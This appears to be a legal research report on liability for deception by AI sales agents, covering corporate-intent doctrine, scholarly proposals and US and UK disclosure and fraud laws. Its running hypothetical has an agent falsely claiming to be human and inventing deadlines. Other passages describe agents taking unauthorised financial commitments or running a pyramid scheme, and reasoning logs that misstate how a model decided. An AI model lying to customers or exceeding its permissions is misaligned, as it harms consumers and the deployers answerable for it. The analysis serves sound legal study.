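Two of the judges went further and discussed how a company forms an intention, in passages reproduced in Hearsay's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*. Justice Gordon adopted Bant's view that companies show their intentions through their systems. She listed sales scripts, pay and promotion criteria, complaint processes and the default settings of automated programs as possible evidence. In her view, the court should infer intent because the college had dismantled controls it knew protected students in order to increase its profit.

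Justice Edelman agreed that a company can act and intend through a system, including an automated one, if the system was built with the authority of the senior people who control the company. Bant thinks this condition may be too strict, because a company could deny responsibility for a long-standing practice that its senior officers had never noticed.

Cheong, a legal scholar, counts two more judges as supporting Gordon's reasoning, although Bant herself calls their endorsement only "arguable". Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, a University of Melbourne commentary, says the ruling extends to virtually every kind of corporate wrongdoing, including wrongdoing through AI. That seems a broad conclusion to draw from a case about one Australian statute, which expressly covers a "system of conduct" and requires no intent to deceive.

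The court also held Blake Wills, a senior executive who later became the college's acting chief executive, personally liable because he knew the essential facts. Similarly, the head tellers in *Bank of New England* knew enough without any pooling of employees' knowledge. Neither court therefore had to decide what happens when no human has the relevant knowledge.

### Whether the seller in (C) intended the lies

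Bant's theory gives a plaintiff an argument in variant (C). The seller launched a sales system with no instruction to disclose, no rule against lying and nobody reading the chats, and the system deceived 600 people. Bant would treat the missing safeguards as possible design choices and expect the seller to prove that they were a mistake. That would be much harder to prove if customers had complained and the seller had changed nothing.

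The agent claimed to be human in 600 of the 5,000 chats where the customer asked whether it was. A rate of 12% looks more like a fault in an agent designed for something else than the result of a design to deceive. The agent's settings are not very informative either, since a sales target shows little more than that the seller wanted sales.

Companies tolerate some effects of their systems, regret others and never notice the rest. An airline's baggage system regularly loses some suitcases, for example, but that isn't its purpose. The management theorist Stafford Beer liked to say that the purpose of a system is what it does, which, taken literally, would make losing suitcases a purpose of the baggage system. Bant avoids this literal reading by treating specific intention as a separate question.

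Edelman separates intention from foresight more firmly. He defines intention as choosing something as an end or as a means to an end, and says that foreseeing a result, even an inevitable one, is only evidence that somebody chose it. The person need not like what he chooses. In Edelman's example, a man who flies to Manchester to escape his pursuers intends to go there even if it is the last place he wants to be. The seller in (C) did not choose deception even in this reluctant sense, because it left the means open.

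A plaintiff could still try Edelman's approach. He says courts should apply the concept of intention to a system as though it were a natural person. If the AI agent is part of the system, and the agent invents deadlines because they close sales, then the system arguably chose deception as a means. This is a better argument than pooling because it at least identifies a purpose. However, it treats the agent's apparent purpose as the company's, and Bant herself says that code has no autonomy in making decisions. The argument would be weaker in (D), where the seller's instruction to disclose is also part of the system.

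The regulator had an easier case against the college because the college knew what its safeguards prevented and removed them to win back business. The trial judge said the situation would have been quite different if the college had been trying to protect people and had misjudged how to do it. The seller in (C) never had a safeguard to remove. Gordon's reasoning would fit much better if the seller had responded to falling sales by taking down a notice that the agent was a bot, but a California court could then infer a manager's purpose without her theory.

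## Scholars' proposals for fault when the machine chose the deception

All the doctrines that depend on the intent of a person or company are hard to apply to variant (C), where the seller asked only for sales and the agent chose to lie. Several scholars accept that there may be no human intent in such cases and propose that the law judge something else. Some would judge how carefully the deployer behaved. Others would examine the software's design, the decision to let it run unsupervised, or the software's own conduct.

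### Reasonable care in place of intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that when people act through AI, the law use objective standards, which judge conduct regardless of what the person was thinking. They argue that present AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do, so a law that depends on intent could end up protecting the people who use them.

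Ayres and Balkin suggest two ways to establish fault. A court could presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or the court could disregard intention and require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program. Ayres and Balkin would apply this standard even where humans who act directly are liable only if they acted with recklessness, knowledge or purpose.

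Some scholars compare the people behind a program to principals and would make them liable in three situations. A principal would be liable for what the program does on its behalf, much as an employer is liable for what a salesman does. It would also be liable if it trained or supervised the program carelessly, or if it hosted the program for others to use without making it reasonably safe. These scholars argue that, in general, using software in place of a human should not lower anyone's duty of care.

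In variant (C), a court following this approach could presume that the agent intended customers to believe "this offer ends tonight". It would then consider the precautions taken by the seller, who gave no instruction about honesty and read none of the chats. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that, given the published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, such harm is now something a deployer "knows or ought to know" about. Those incidents involved unauthorised and irreversible actions, not sales talk, but a court could reason about deception in the same way. The seller was probably careless, and under Ayres and Balkin's proposal that would be enough.

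The presumed intention would not be enough under section 17941, because it belongs to the program and not to the person who uses it. Extending the presumption to the seller would also go beyond the tort rule that Ayres and Balkin cite, which treats substantial certainty about a result as intent. A seller that never tested its agent has no such certainty. In a shorter version of their essay for the University of Oxford's law blog, Ayres and Balkin base the presumption on what the actor knows.

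Their proposal would therefore require legislation. They point to a bill that two U.S. senators introduced in December 2023. It would have removed the scienter requirement from securities law for AI and made people liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

Ayres and Balkin still leave some room for human intent. They would treat prompting a model for damaging claims about a public figure, whether or not the claims are true, as "actual malice", the knowing or reckless falsehood that American libel law requires in such cases. By the same reasoning, a seller that told its agent to say whatever would close the sale, true or not, would itself have a guilty state of mind, but the seller in (C) gave no such instruction.

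The most serious objection concerns free speech, because intent requirements protect speakers who might otherwise stay silent for fear of making a mistake. The U.S. Supreme Court gave this reason in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), when it required prosecutors to prove that a man charged over online threats had some awareness that they were threatening. Ayres and Balkin answer that software has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. But the people who would pay the damages can be frightened into silence, including the artists whose bots EFF worried about in 2018. Their answer is stronger when the deployer is a subscription seller, because the Constitution gives misleading commercial speech little protection.

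### Reading fault from the software's design

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) still look for human fault, but they do so by examining the AI system. Under their "permeable legal fiction", a court would analyse the system as if it had aims and foresight, then look through it to the people whose choices gave it those features. They contrast this with corporate personhood, which can hide the humans behind a company.

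The court would examine three features:

- Goal-directedness is a substitute for intent. The evidence includes the reward function, which is the rule that scores a model's behaviour during training, and the examples that its makers used to adjust it.
- Predictive processing is a substitute for foresight. The evidence includes the information in the training data and any warnings or risk scores that the system recorded.
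- Safety architecture is a substitute for care. The evidence includes filters, human approval steps and testing.

Mukherjee and Chang assess the third feature with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A person is careless if B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose an invented deadline costs a customer $50 on average. In the running example, 0.2 percent of chats contain one, so the expected loss is 10 cents per chat, or $10,000 over the month. If the seller could have prevented nearly all of these lies with a $2,000 program that checks deadline claims against the real offer, it was careless not to use one.

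To trace the fault to a person, Mukherjee and Chang would next draw a diagram, the Operational Agency Graph, with people, organisations and AI systems as points and their interactions as lines. In (C), lines would run to the agent from the manager who wrote "maximise sales" and from the company that trained the model, and from the agent to the deceived customers. A court would then use the three features to help decide how much each human choice contributed to the lies.

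This method probably would not establish an intent to deceive in (C). Mukherjee and Chang think that a goal to "maximize user engagement at all costs" might show recklessness or negligence, rather than specific intent, when the system foreseeably produces harmful content. "Maximise sales" is milder because it lacks "at all costs". They would find specific intent if someone had designed the system's reward function to get around copyright protection, which is closer to variant (A).

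A deployer could object that most of this evidence concerns the model's developer, who chose the reward function and the training data, while the seller wrote only a short instruction. Mukherjee and Chang could reply that their diagram is meant to separate such contributions, and that the seller's own instructions, permissions and filters remain evidence against the seller. That is a good reply, but it means the method can only uncover a purpose that some human had.

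The legal basis for the first feature is also weaker than they suggest. They cite *Bank of New England* for combining several employees' knowledge and purposes into one corporate mind, but the jury instruction in that case combined only their knowledge.

### What an agent's reasoning log can prove

Many AI agents write out intermediate reasoning before they act. Suppose the seller's records contain this passage: "The customer is hesitating. The offer has no end date, but a deadline might close the sale." This would be powerful evidence of intent to deceive if a salesman had written it, but when software produced it, the plaintiff has to explain whose intent it shows.

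The state of mind required for fault can't be the agent's, because the law does not recognise that the agent has one. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) adds that apparent reasoning in a model's output does not indicate an inner life. The required state of mind isn't automatically the seller's either, since nobody at the company wrote or read the deceptive passage.

The log could still help the plaintiff prove other things. It suggests that the false deadline was not a simple mistake about the offer, and it may show what humans told the agent to do. If the next line reads "my instructions say to create urgency even when there is none", the plaintiff has found an instruction that a person probably wrote, and can demand the original. If an employee reads the log, or receives an alert that describes it, the company has specific notice of the lie from then on. Mukherjee and Chang would go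 further and treat warnings in a system's logs as constructive knowledge, even if nobody read them. Constructive knowledge would support a negligence claim, but it would not show what the seller wanted.

The agent's written reasoning may also misdescribe how it reached its decision. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which biased prompts led models to give plausible explanations that did not reflect their actual computation. An auditor who relies on such explanations can reach the wrong conclusion. This problem affects both sides, because an innocent-looking log does not prove that a false statement was a mistake.

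Experts could test the agent's behaviour instead. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a procedure for deciding whether an agent acted intentionally towards a particular result. Investigators first calculate a score, the "intention quotient", from the recorded events. A score above an upper threshold counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and one below a lower threshold as evidence against it. If the score falls in between, the investigators generate variations on the events and calculate the average score across them. They also need evidence that the agent had enough influence over the result for the score to be meaningful. They stop when the evidence is sufficient or they reach a preset limit on the number of variations.

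An expert could apply this idea to variant (C) by replaying the seller's chats with small changes. Suppose the agent invents a deadline in 30 of 1,000 replays where the customer hesitates, but in only 1 of 1,000 where the customer has already decided to buy. That pattern would suggest a sales tactic, regardless of what is in the reasoning log. It would strengthen an argument like Diamantis's, which compares the agent with human staff who behave the same way. Under section 17941, the plaintiff would still need evidence that the seller wanted the tactic.

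*TRACE* (2026) points out that a model's intermediate reasoning is discarded once the answer appears. A plaintiff might therefore have a complete transcript of a lie but no record of the reasoning that led to it.

### The decision to run an agent without review

*Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) would require companies to keep such records. The main evidence in Yao's proposal is the interaction log, which covers the human's instructions, the agent's messages, its use of other software and any approvals. If the company that controlled the logging kept incomplete or selective records, a court could draw an inference against it or make it disprove the plaintiff's account. In (C), this would help a plaintiff show that the agent had lied, but inferring from missing records that the seller had wanted the lies would be a much larger step.

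The framework is for tort claims, and it avoids looking for intent inside either the user or the model. Yao would examine the particular step that caused harm and use the log to answer four questions:

- Did a human give the agent a broad objective?
- Does an ordinary chain of means and ends connect that objective to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions?
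- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by taking a step that was irreversible or affected outsiders?

Yao illustrates the method with a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The man had authorised the goal but not this way of reaching it. Yao compares him to a client who hires an independent contractor and leaves the methods to the contractor. The client is generally not liable for those methods, so the blame would fall mainly on whoever let the agent make financial commitments without limiting its spending or requiring it to ask for approval.

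In variant (C), the seller supplied the objective, and an invented deadline is an obvious way to pursue it. The agent had permission to send messages, but nobody approved the false statements it made to outsiders. Under Yao's approach, the deadline was an unauthorised means to an authorised end. The man in Davos was only a user, but the seller also deployed the agent and decided what it could send without review. The seller could therefore be liable for failing to put limits on the agent.

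Yao treats that decision as a relevant act in itself. If a user has a meaningful opportunity to review an agent's actions and knowingly switches to an autonomous mode, the log records a "user-authorized relaxation of control", which can increase the user's share of the fault. Yao reasons similarly about the coding agent that published an attack on the Shamblog's author. The operator's liability would depend on how much autonomy he knowingly granted and whether he ignored warning signs. Under this approach, a plaintiff in (C) could also examine a human decision, even though no human read the messages. For section 17941, however, that decision proves only that the seller used a bot, not that the seller meant to mislead anyone.

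The obvious weakness in the comparison with a contractor is that nobody can sue an AI agent. A client can usually avoid liability because the victim can sue the contractor instead. Yao answers that the developer or deployer would be liable in the agent's place. This answer works in (C), where the deployer is the seller.

It works less well if an agent abandons its objective, for instance by collecting customers' passwords for reasons unrelated to sales. Yao would compare this to an employee's frolic and shift liability from the user to the developer. DeMott's view that users of software have no such defence seems closer to existing agency law.

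Yao also discusses AB 316, a California law enacted in October 2025 that prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence. The law would help a plaintiff if the seller said that the agent had acted by itself. But the seller in (C) argues instead that the plaintiff has not proved the purpose that section 17941 requires, and AB 316 does not satisfy that requirement.

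### The responsibility gap in criminal law

Criminal law has more difficulty when a mental state is missing, because many serious offences require one. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through an online labour platform to do the physical work, and the user is horrified to find out.

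Krook considers the possible defendants. The user gave a lawful instruction and did not intend the crime, and the developer did not foresee it. The people the agent hired may not have known what they were working on, and the agent itself is not a legal person. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm caused by a machine that nobody can properly be held responsible for.

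Krook considers five scenarios with four possible defendants each and finds only one clear case of liability, a user who deliberately orders a crime. Ten of the 20 outcomes depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and in nine the party is not liable. These figures count entries in tables, so they don't measure how often real crimes would go unpunished. Three of the five scenarios also include a user who could be guilty, depending on the facts.

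Variant (C) closely resembles the pyramid scheme because the seller gave a lawful instruction and the agent chose unlawful means. Krook would find that the seller had no criminal intent.

Krook, who mostly discusses English law, suggests that a user who intends one crime is responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as a possible outcome. This could matter in (A), where the seller ordered a lie about identity and might have foreseen other lies. But the suggestion relies on *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen*, whose approach the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* (2016). The court held that foresight is evidence of intent and not a substitute for it.

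To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability for users who take commonly known risks and a new offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. Krook would also use Bant's theory to judge the companies that develop AI.

One model for the strict liability is the United Kingdom's Animals Act 1971, which can make the keeper of a dangerous animal liable without fault. Under a similar rule for AI, a court would identify the agent's keeper and decide whether the keeper knew that this agent was dangerous. The seller in (D) had seen its agent lie and would probably be liable. The seller in (C) had no such experience and might avoid liability, unless the court thought that the danger of giving agents sales targets was common knowledge. Krook concedes that such a rule would not cover dangers that the user could not have known about.

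Strict criminal liability can be criticized for punishing people who did nothing blameworthy. Krook replies that it encourages vigilance and that the law already accepts it for hazards such as chemical manufacturing. This defense is more persuasive for an agent that could attack a power station than for one that sells subscriptions, where an ordinary civil penalty could have much of the same effect.

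### Whether to punish the AI itself

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, consider convicting the AI itself when it causes harm that would be criminal if a person caused it, and no human behind the AI can be identified as a criminal. Variant (C) could be such a case if selling through these lies were a crime.

The law already punishes companies, although they have no minds of their own. Abbott and Sarch think a coherent theory of punishment for AI could rely on this precedent, on strict criminal liability and on the familiar rules of imputation. In their view, punishing an AI could deter future harm and express society's condemnation of what happened, and it need not violate the principle that punishment should not exceed culpability.

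They nevertheless conclude that punishing AI is not justified, because it might have significant drawbacks and would certainly require radical changes in the law. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

Krook also objects on practical grounds that if a court punished one copy of an agent, the user could start another, and if it punished the whole model, it would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong. In (C), shutting down the sales agent would matter mainly because it would cost the seller money, which a court could do more directly with a fine. A defender of punishing the agent could correctly answer that a fine for carelessness does not condemn the deception as deception, but probably few of the 200 customers would feel vindicated by the conviction of a computer program.

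### Giving AI agents a corporate form

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) agree that the law needs to hold humans liable, but think it will also need to act on AI agents directly. They compare a system that holds only humans liable to one in which Walmart could be sued over an employee's murders but the employee could not. The employee knows what he is planning and can easily prevent the crime, while the company may have had no warning. Similarly, even a careful deployer can't supervise everything its agents do.

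They distinguish "thin" from "thick" identification. Thin identification connects an AI's action to a human who might be responsible for it, and they cite section 17941 as an example of a law that depends on this. Thick identification separates AI agents from one another according to their goals, so that a penalty affects the agent that misbehaved. This is difficult because agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. If the seller's system used one model to plan sales tactics and another to write the messages, a court might not know which to penalise.

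Their solution is the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation. Humans would own it and have to disclose their ownership, but AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be a party to lawsuits. Each of its legally valid actions would carry a digital certificate identifying the A-corp. Because AI systems need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, the systems in charge would have reason to avoid behaviour that cost the A-corp its assets. This argument assumes only that the systems respond to incentives, not that they are conscious.

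If the seller in (C) ran its sales through an A-corp, deceived customers could sue the A-corp and collect from its assets. The human owners could also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. This might work well for a claim that does not require intent.

A claim under section 17941 would be harder. The bot law's definition of a "person" includes any "other legal entity", so an A-corp could probably be a defendant. The plaintiff would then have to prove that the A-corp intended to mislead. Courts normally find a company's intent in the people who run it, but no people run an A-corp. The legislature would need to say that the goals of the AI systems in charge count as the A-corp's own. A plaintiff might then be able to prove intent in (C), though against the A-corp and not the humans who owned it.

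Humans could also use A-corps to protect themselves. A seller might put its riskiest agent into an A-corp with few assets, leaving deceived customers with nothing to collect. Arbel and colleagues partly address this with rules on disclosing ownership and holding owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. However, they also want A-corps to protect owners' other property from an agent's mistakes, and the stronger that protection, the less reason owners have to be careful.

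### Present law and proposed law

Most of these works make claims about current law and also propose changes to it. A plaintiff could use the claims in court today, but a judge or legislature would first have to adopt the proposed changes.

| Work | Claim about present law | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | Contract and tort law already use objective standards | Reasonable care replaces purpose, knowledge and recklessness when people act through AI |
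| Mukherjee and Chang | Courts already infer intent from conduct and internal records | Courts use three features of an AI system as evidence of human fault |
| Yao | Existing tort rules can divide the fault if the interaction is on record | Agents need approval steps and secure logs to meet the standard of care |
| Krook | Criminal law has a gap when an agent exceeds a lawful instruction | Strict liability covers well-known risks |
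| Abbott and Sarch | Criminal law falls short when there is no identifiable human criminal | Modest changes to criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability |
| Arbel and colleagues | The law has no reliable way to tell AI agents apart | AI agents operate through corporations that humans own |

None of the six works claims that a court can already treat an AI agent's apparent purpose as its deployer's. All six also hold that using autonomous software should not end human responsibility, although Arbel and colleagues don't think that responsibility will be sufficient by itself.

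Scholars differ most over what deployers can foresee. Krook emphasises how hard it is for a user to predict an agent's decisions, while Ayres and Balkin expect people to guard against risks that a reasonable person would recognise. Yao takes a position between these, arguing that a general type of failure may be foreseeable, which helps establish a duty of care, but that this does not settle how to divide fault when several parties contributed to a particular failure.

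## Laws that remove the need to prove intent

Legislatures can avoid the scholars' disagreement about foresight by changing what a plaintiff has to prove. They can also take the smaller step of removing one defense, as California did in AB 316, which Yao discusses.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. When a plaintiff sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, the defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

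No defendant had yet won with that excuse. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) calls it a "theoretical defense" and cites only Air Canada's failed attempt to use it. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood the bill's aim but feared that courts might exclude all evidence about an AI system's behaviour. California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records that the Senate clarified this point on September 2, 2025.

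As amended, the section lets a defendant present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". An affirmative defence is a reason the defendant is not liable even if the plaintiff proves her case. The defendant may also present evidence that someone else shares the fault. The subscription seller could still argue that a customer would have bought anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the invented deadlines, or that the model's developer was partly to blame.

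### Whether "we never intended this" blames the AI

The seller in variant (C) would tell a court that it never asked for lies and did not want them. A plaintiff could reply that this is the forbidden excuse in other words, because if nobody at the company chose the deception, the agent must have come up with it alone. The section abolishes a defence and also provides that the defendant "may not assert" the agent's autonomy. The list of what a defendant may still present does not mention intent.

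The seller would answer that it isn't disputing what caused the harm. It can accept that the agent lied, that the lies were legally its own statements and that they cost customers money, and still deny that it intended any of this. Intent is part of what the plaintiff has to prove, so a seller that denies it is not raising a defence. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) takes this view, stating that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims and that defendants may present evidence in rebuttal. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, agreed that it did not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove. Both were commenting on an earlier draft, but the September amendments only made the bill more favourable to defendants.

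The seller has the better argument. The omission of intent from the list of preserved evidence proves little, because the list is loosely drafted. It treats causation as an affirmative defence, when causation is normally part of the plaintiff's case. It would also be strange to let the seller present evidence on causation, the subject of the ban, but not on intent.

Even if a judge accepted the plaintiff's reading and forbade the seller to mention the agent's independence, the plaintiff would still need evidence that the seller wanted customers to be deceived, and the seller's silence is not evidence of that.

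The section is more useful in claims that don't require proof of intent. If a customer sued the seller for negligence over a deadline the agent invented, the seller could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent had acted alone. The section may not apply when the Attorney General sues for penalties, because it concerns harm "to the plaintiff" and the state is not one of the customers who were harmed.

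The Assembly committee's staff asked how claims that require intent, such as fraud, would apply when an AI is the source of the harm, and cited Ayres and Balkin's essay. They did not answer the question, and left the legislature to examine later whether to update the liability rules.

### Utah's two rules

Utah has a similar rule, but it concerns who made the statement instead of what caused the harm. Under Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a defendant accused of violating the state's consumer protection statutes cannot use as a defence that generative AI "made the violative statement" or "undertook the violative act". This stops the seller from disowning the 600 false answers. But someone must still prove a violation, and if the statute requires intent, that includes proving intent.

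Utah dealt with intent separately. Its consumer sales statute lists many deceptive acts, and the list used to apply only to a supplier who committed them "knowingly or intentionally". Utah Legislature's *Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) deleted those words, and Utah Code's *Deceptive act or practice by supplier* (2026) still omits them. The listed acts include claiming a price advantage that does not exist and falsely advertising "final days". If the customers in the running example had lived in Utah, the 200 invented deadlines would probably have violated this statute, whatever the seller intended.

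Utah also requires sellers to disclose their use of generative AI when a customer clearly asks about it. All 600 false answers would breach this duty if the customers' questions were clear enough. The fine is up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum would be $1.5 million. California's maximum is the same if each of the 600 chats counts as a violation, but Utah's regulator would not have to prove any purpose.

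A seller can avoid this liability if its AI discloses what it is at the start and "throughout the interaction". The wording seems to require the AI itself to make the disclosure, so a notice above the chat window might not be enough, especially if the agent then claimed to be human. The state's consumer protection division can make rules on which forms of disclosure qualify.

Utah's criminal provision makes a smaller change than it appears to. StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024) described it as a way to hold people responsible for crimes they commit through generative AI. Under Utah Code's *Culpability Generally*, a person may be guilty of an offence if they commit it with the aid of generative AI or "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" generative AI to commit it.

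A prosecutor might argue that "intentionally" applies only to "prompts". The seller in (C) would then be guilty for having "otherwise" caused the agent to deceive people. But neighbouring sections of the code still require whatever mental state the offence specifies. If the offence specifies none and does not impose strict liability, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. The provision therefore has the same limit as the old rule on innocent instruments.

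### Disclosure duties without an intent element

New Jersey's bot law began as a bill with nearly the same intent requirements as California's section 17941. A Senate committee deleted those requirements in November 2019, as the marked-up text in the New Jersey Legislature's *P.L. 2019, Chapter 486* (2020) shows. The official summary at the end still describes a ban on using bots "to deceive", although a violation no longer requires any deception.

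The enacted version, New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 486*, prohibits using a bot to sell or advertise merchandise or real estate, or to solicit support in elections, unless the user clearly discloses the bot at the outset. The committee also improved on California's awkward definition of a bot by referring to posts that a "live natural person" did not directly generate, so no one can argue that an AI agent's messages fall outside the law because they are legally the company's own.

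If the seller in (C) gave its New Jersey customers no notice, it would violate this law in all 100,000 chats, including the 95,000 in which nobody asked about the agent. The law does not define "merchandise", but the word includes services in the state's consumer fraud statute, so subscriptions are probably covered. The penalty is $2,500 for a first offence, $5,000 for a second and $10,000 for each later one. If every chat were a separate offence, the total would be almost $1 billion. A court would surely look for a way to count fewer offences, perhaps by treating the whole deployment as one.

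Maine Revised Statutes' *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) prohibits using a chatbot in trade only when doing so "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking the chatbot is human and the consumer does not receive clear notice that it is not. A court therefore has to consider how the chatbot appears to customers, not what the seller intended. DLA Piper adds that a plaintiff need not show that the chatbot actually misled anyone.

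The human name and photograph in variant (B) fit Maine's test well. Variant (C) is a little harder because many customers now expect a chat window to contain a bot. But the customers who asked were evidently unsure, and the 600 chats with a false answer almost certainly violate the law. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* points out that the law does not specify when the notice must come, so the seller might defend some of the other chats by arguing that an honest answer was sufficient notice.

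Neither law covers the invented deadlines. A seller that puts "You are chatting with an AI" at the top of every conversation can comply with the New Jersey law even if its agent keeps inventing deadlines. To challenge those lies, a plaintiff or regulator needs a general law against deception.

### The federal deception standard

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is the main federal law that does not require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone. The FTC has used the same basic test since 1983, according to National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* (2026). A company violates the section if a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decision.

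In variant (C), "this offer ends tonight" is a false claim about the offer and likely to hurry a purchase, so the 200 deadlines should satisfy the test. The small share of the seller's customers who heard one, 0.2 percent, should not matter, because the test concerns how a reasonable consumer would understand the claim, and everyone who heard it was likely to believe it. The seller might still use that figure to persuade the FTC to spend its time on a worse offender.

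The case is less clear for the 400 customers who heard only the lie about identity. In DLA Piper's view, federal law requires a company to disclose a chatbot only if its presence is unexpected and material. A customer who asks whether she is talking to a human presumably cares about the answer, but the FTC would have to show that the answer was likely to affect her decision to subscribe.

An FTC proposal of July 2026 might give the seller another argument. According to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), the proposal distinguishes a company's deliberate steering of a model's answers from "hallucinations", which are errors caused by the technology's limits. Hallucinations alone would not raise concerns under Section 5. The seller could call its invented deadlines hallucinations, which would reintroduce something like an intent requirement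 into a test that has none.

That would stretch the proposal too far. It was a non-binding draft, mainly about AI companies that secretly distort answers to factual questions, not shops that make false claims about their own prices.

The proposal also warned that companies might deceive consumers by altering accurate output to comply with state AI laws. EPIC (2026), a privacy and consumer advocacy group, replied that breaking such laws is more likely to be deceptive than obeying them. The International Center for Law & Economics, which wanted tighter limits on the FTC's enforcement, knew of no state AI law that made it impossible for a company to obey the federal Act. The Maine and New Jersey duties are unlikely to conflict with Section 5, because a notice that a chatbot is a chatbot is accurate.

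The table shows how each law applies to the seller in (C), assuming its customers live in the relevant state and it posts no notice.

| Law | What triggers it | Result in variant (C) |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 17941 | Using a bot with a linked set of deceptive purposes | Probably no violation |
| Maine | A reasonable consumer may take the chatbot for a human | Violation in the 600 chats, and arguably in others |
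| New Jersey | A bot sells or advertises without disclosure at the outset | Violation from the first chat |
| Utah | The AI is not disclosed on request, or a listed false claim accompanies a sale | Violation in the 600 chats, with a further false claim in 200 |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | A material claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Violation for the 200 deadlines, arguable for the other 400 chats |

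### Punishing a company for failing to prevent fraud

In the United Kingdom, a large organisation commits a crime under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 if an "associated person" commits fraud intending to benefit it. *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the prosecution does not have to show that any senior person knew about the fraud. An organisation is large if it meets two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees.

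The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. WilmerHale advises companies to keep records of their prompts and drafts, make a senior manager accountable for risky uses of AI, and test their controls at launch and afterwards. The defence gives companies a reason to investigate their own agents. The tests in variant (D) are evidence against the seller under a recklessness standard, but under the British approach they could help the seller if it acted on the results.

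The offence still requires a human to have committed fraud. An associated person can be an employee, a legal agent, a subsidiary or anyone else who performs services for the organisation. An AI agent might be said to perform services, but it is not a person in English law, and it has no knowledge or belief by which a court could judge whether it was dishonest. The prosecution must prove the underlying fraud beyond reasonable doubt, even if nobody is ever charged with it.

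In WilmerHale's example, a finance director approves an AI-written announcement that a contract has been concluded, although he knows it has not been signed. Fraud by false representation also covers someone who knows that a statement "might be" untrue, so a director who only recognised the risk and approved the text without checking could also be guilty. The director would be an associated person, and his company could be liable for failing to prevent his fraud.

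Nobody in (C) approves the messages. A prosecutor could look for a manager who knew the agent might be inventing deadlines but dishonestly left it running, intending the company to profit. That manager would be an associated person, although her lawyers would dispute that she had "made" statements she never saw. If no such manager exists, the company commits no offence, however poor its procedures are.

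Parliament could extend the offence to AI agents, but it would need to replace the fraud element with something a court can find without proof of a state of mind, such as a false statement that would have been fraudulent if made by an employee who knew the facts. Adding AI agents to the list of associated persons would not be enough, because the offence would still require the agent to act dishonestly.

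### What honest deployers risk

The main objection to dropping intent is that it makes honest deployers liable when their agents make mistakes. TechNet feared that even AB 316, which does not change the elements of a claim, would lead to strict liability and discourage companies from using AI. The concern is more justified for laws that do remove the intent requirement. A seller that tested its agent for months and corrected every fault it found would still violate Utah's sales statute if the agent invented a single deadline.

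The defense of holding sellers liable without proof of intent for an agent's lies about identity is that compliance is easy. A seller in Maine or New Jersey can post a fixed notice and does not have to predict what its agent will say. No notice can prevent false claims about prices, so a legislature has to reduce the penalty for those instead.

Utah does this in two ways. Courts must consider the supplier's efforts to prevent violations when they set fines. And if the supplier proves that a violation was a genuine error despite procedures "reasonably adapted to avoid the error", customers who sue as a class can recover only what the supplier gained from it. If the 200 customers lost $50 each but the seller gained only $30 from each, the class would recover $6,000 instead of $10,000. The seller in (C) would not qualify for this reduction because it had no such procedures.

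Holding some honest sellers liable may be better than giving sellers a reason to keep their instructions to AI vague. WilmerHale cites research finding that people were more willing to behave dishonestly when they delegated work to AI, especially when they gave it a goal instead of explicit instructions. An employee who would never write "lie about the deadline" may be comfortable writing "maximise sales". Requiring proof of intent protects the person who chooses the vaguer wording, even if he half expects the same result.

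### Free speech and degrees of blame

General disclosure duties also raise the free-speech objection that led California to narrow its bot law in 2018. EFF has continued to oppose compulsory labels in other settings. EFF (2026) argued that the disclaimers contemplated in the FTC's proposal on AI accuracy would worsen the proposal's First Amendment problems. But whether an AI's answers are accurate is far more contentious than whether the speaker is a machine.

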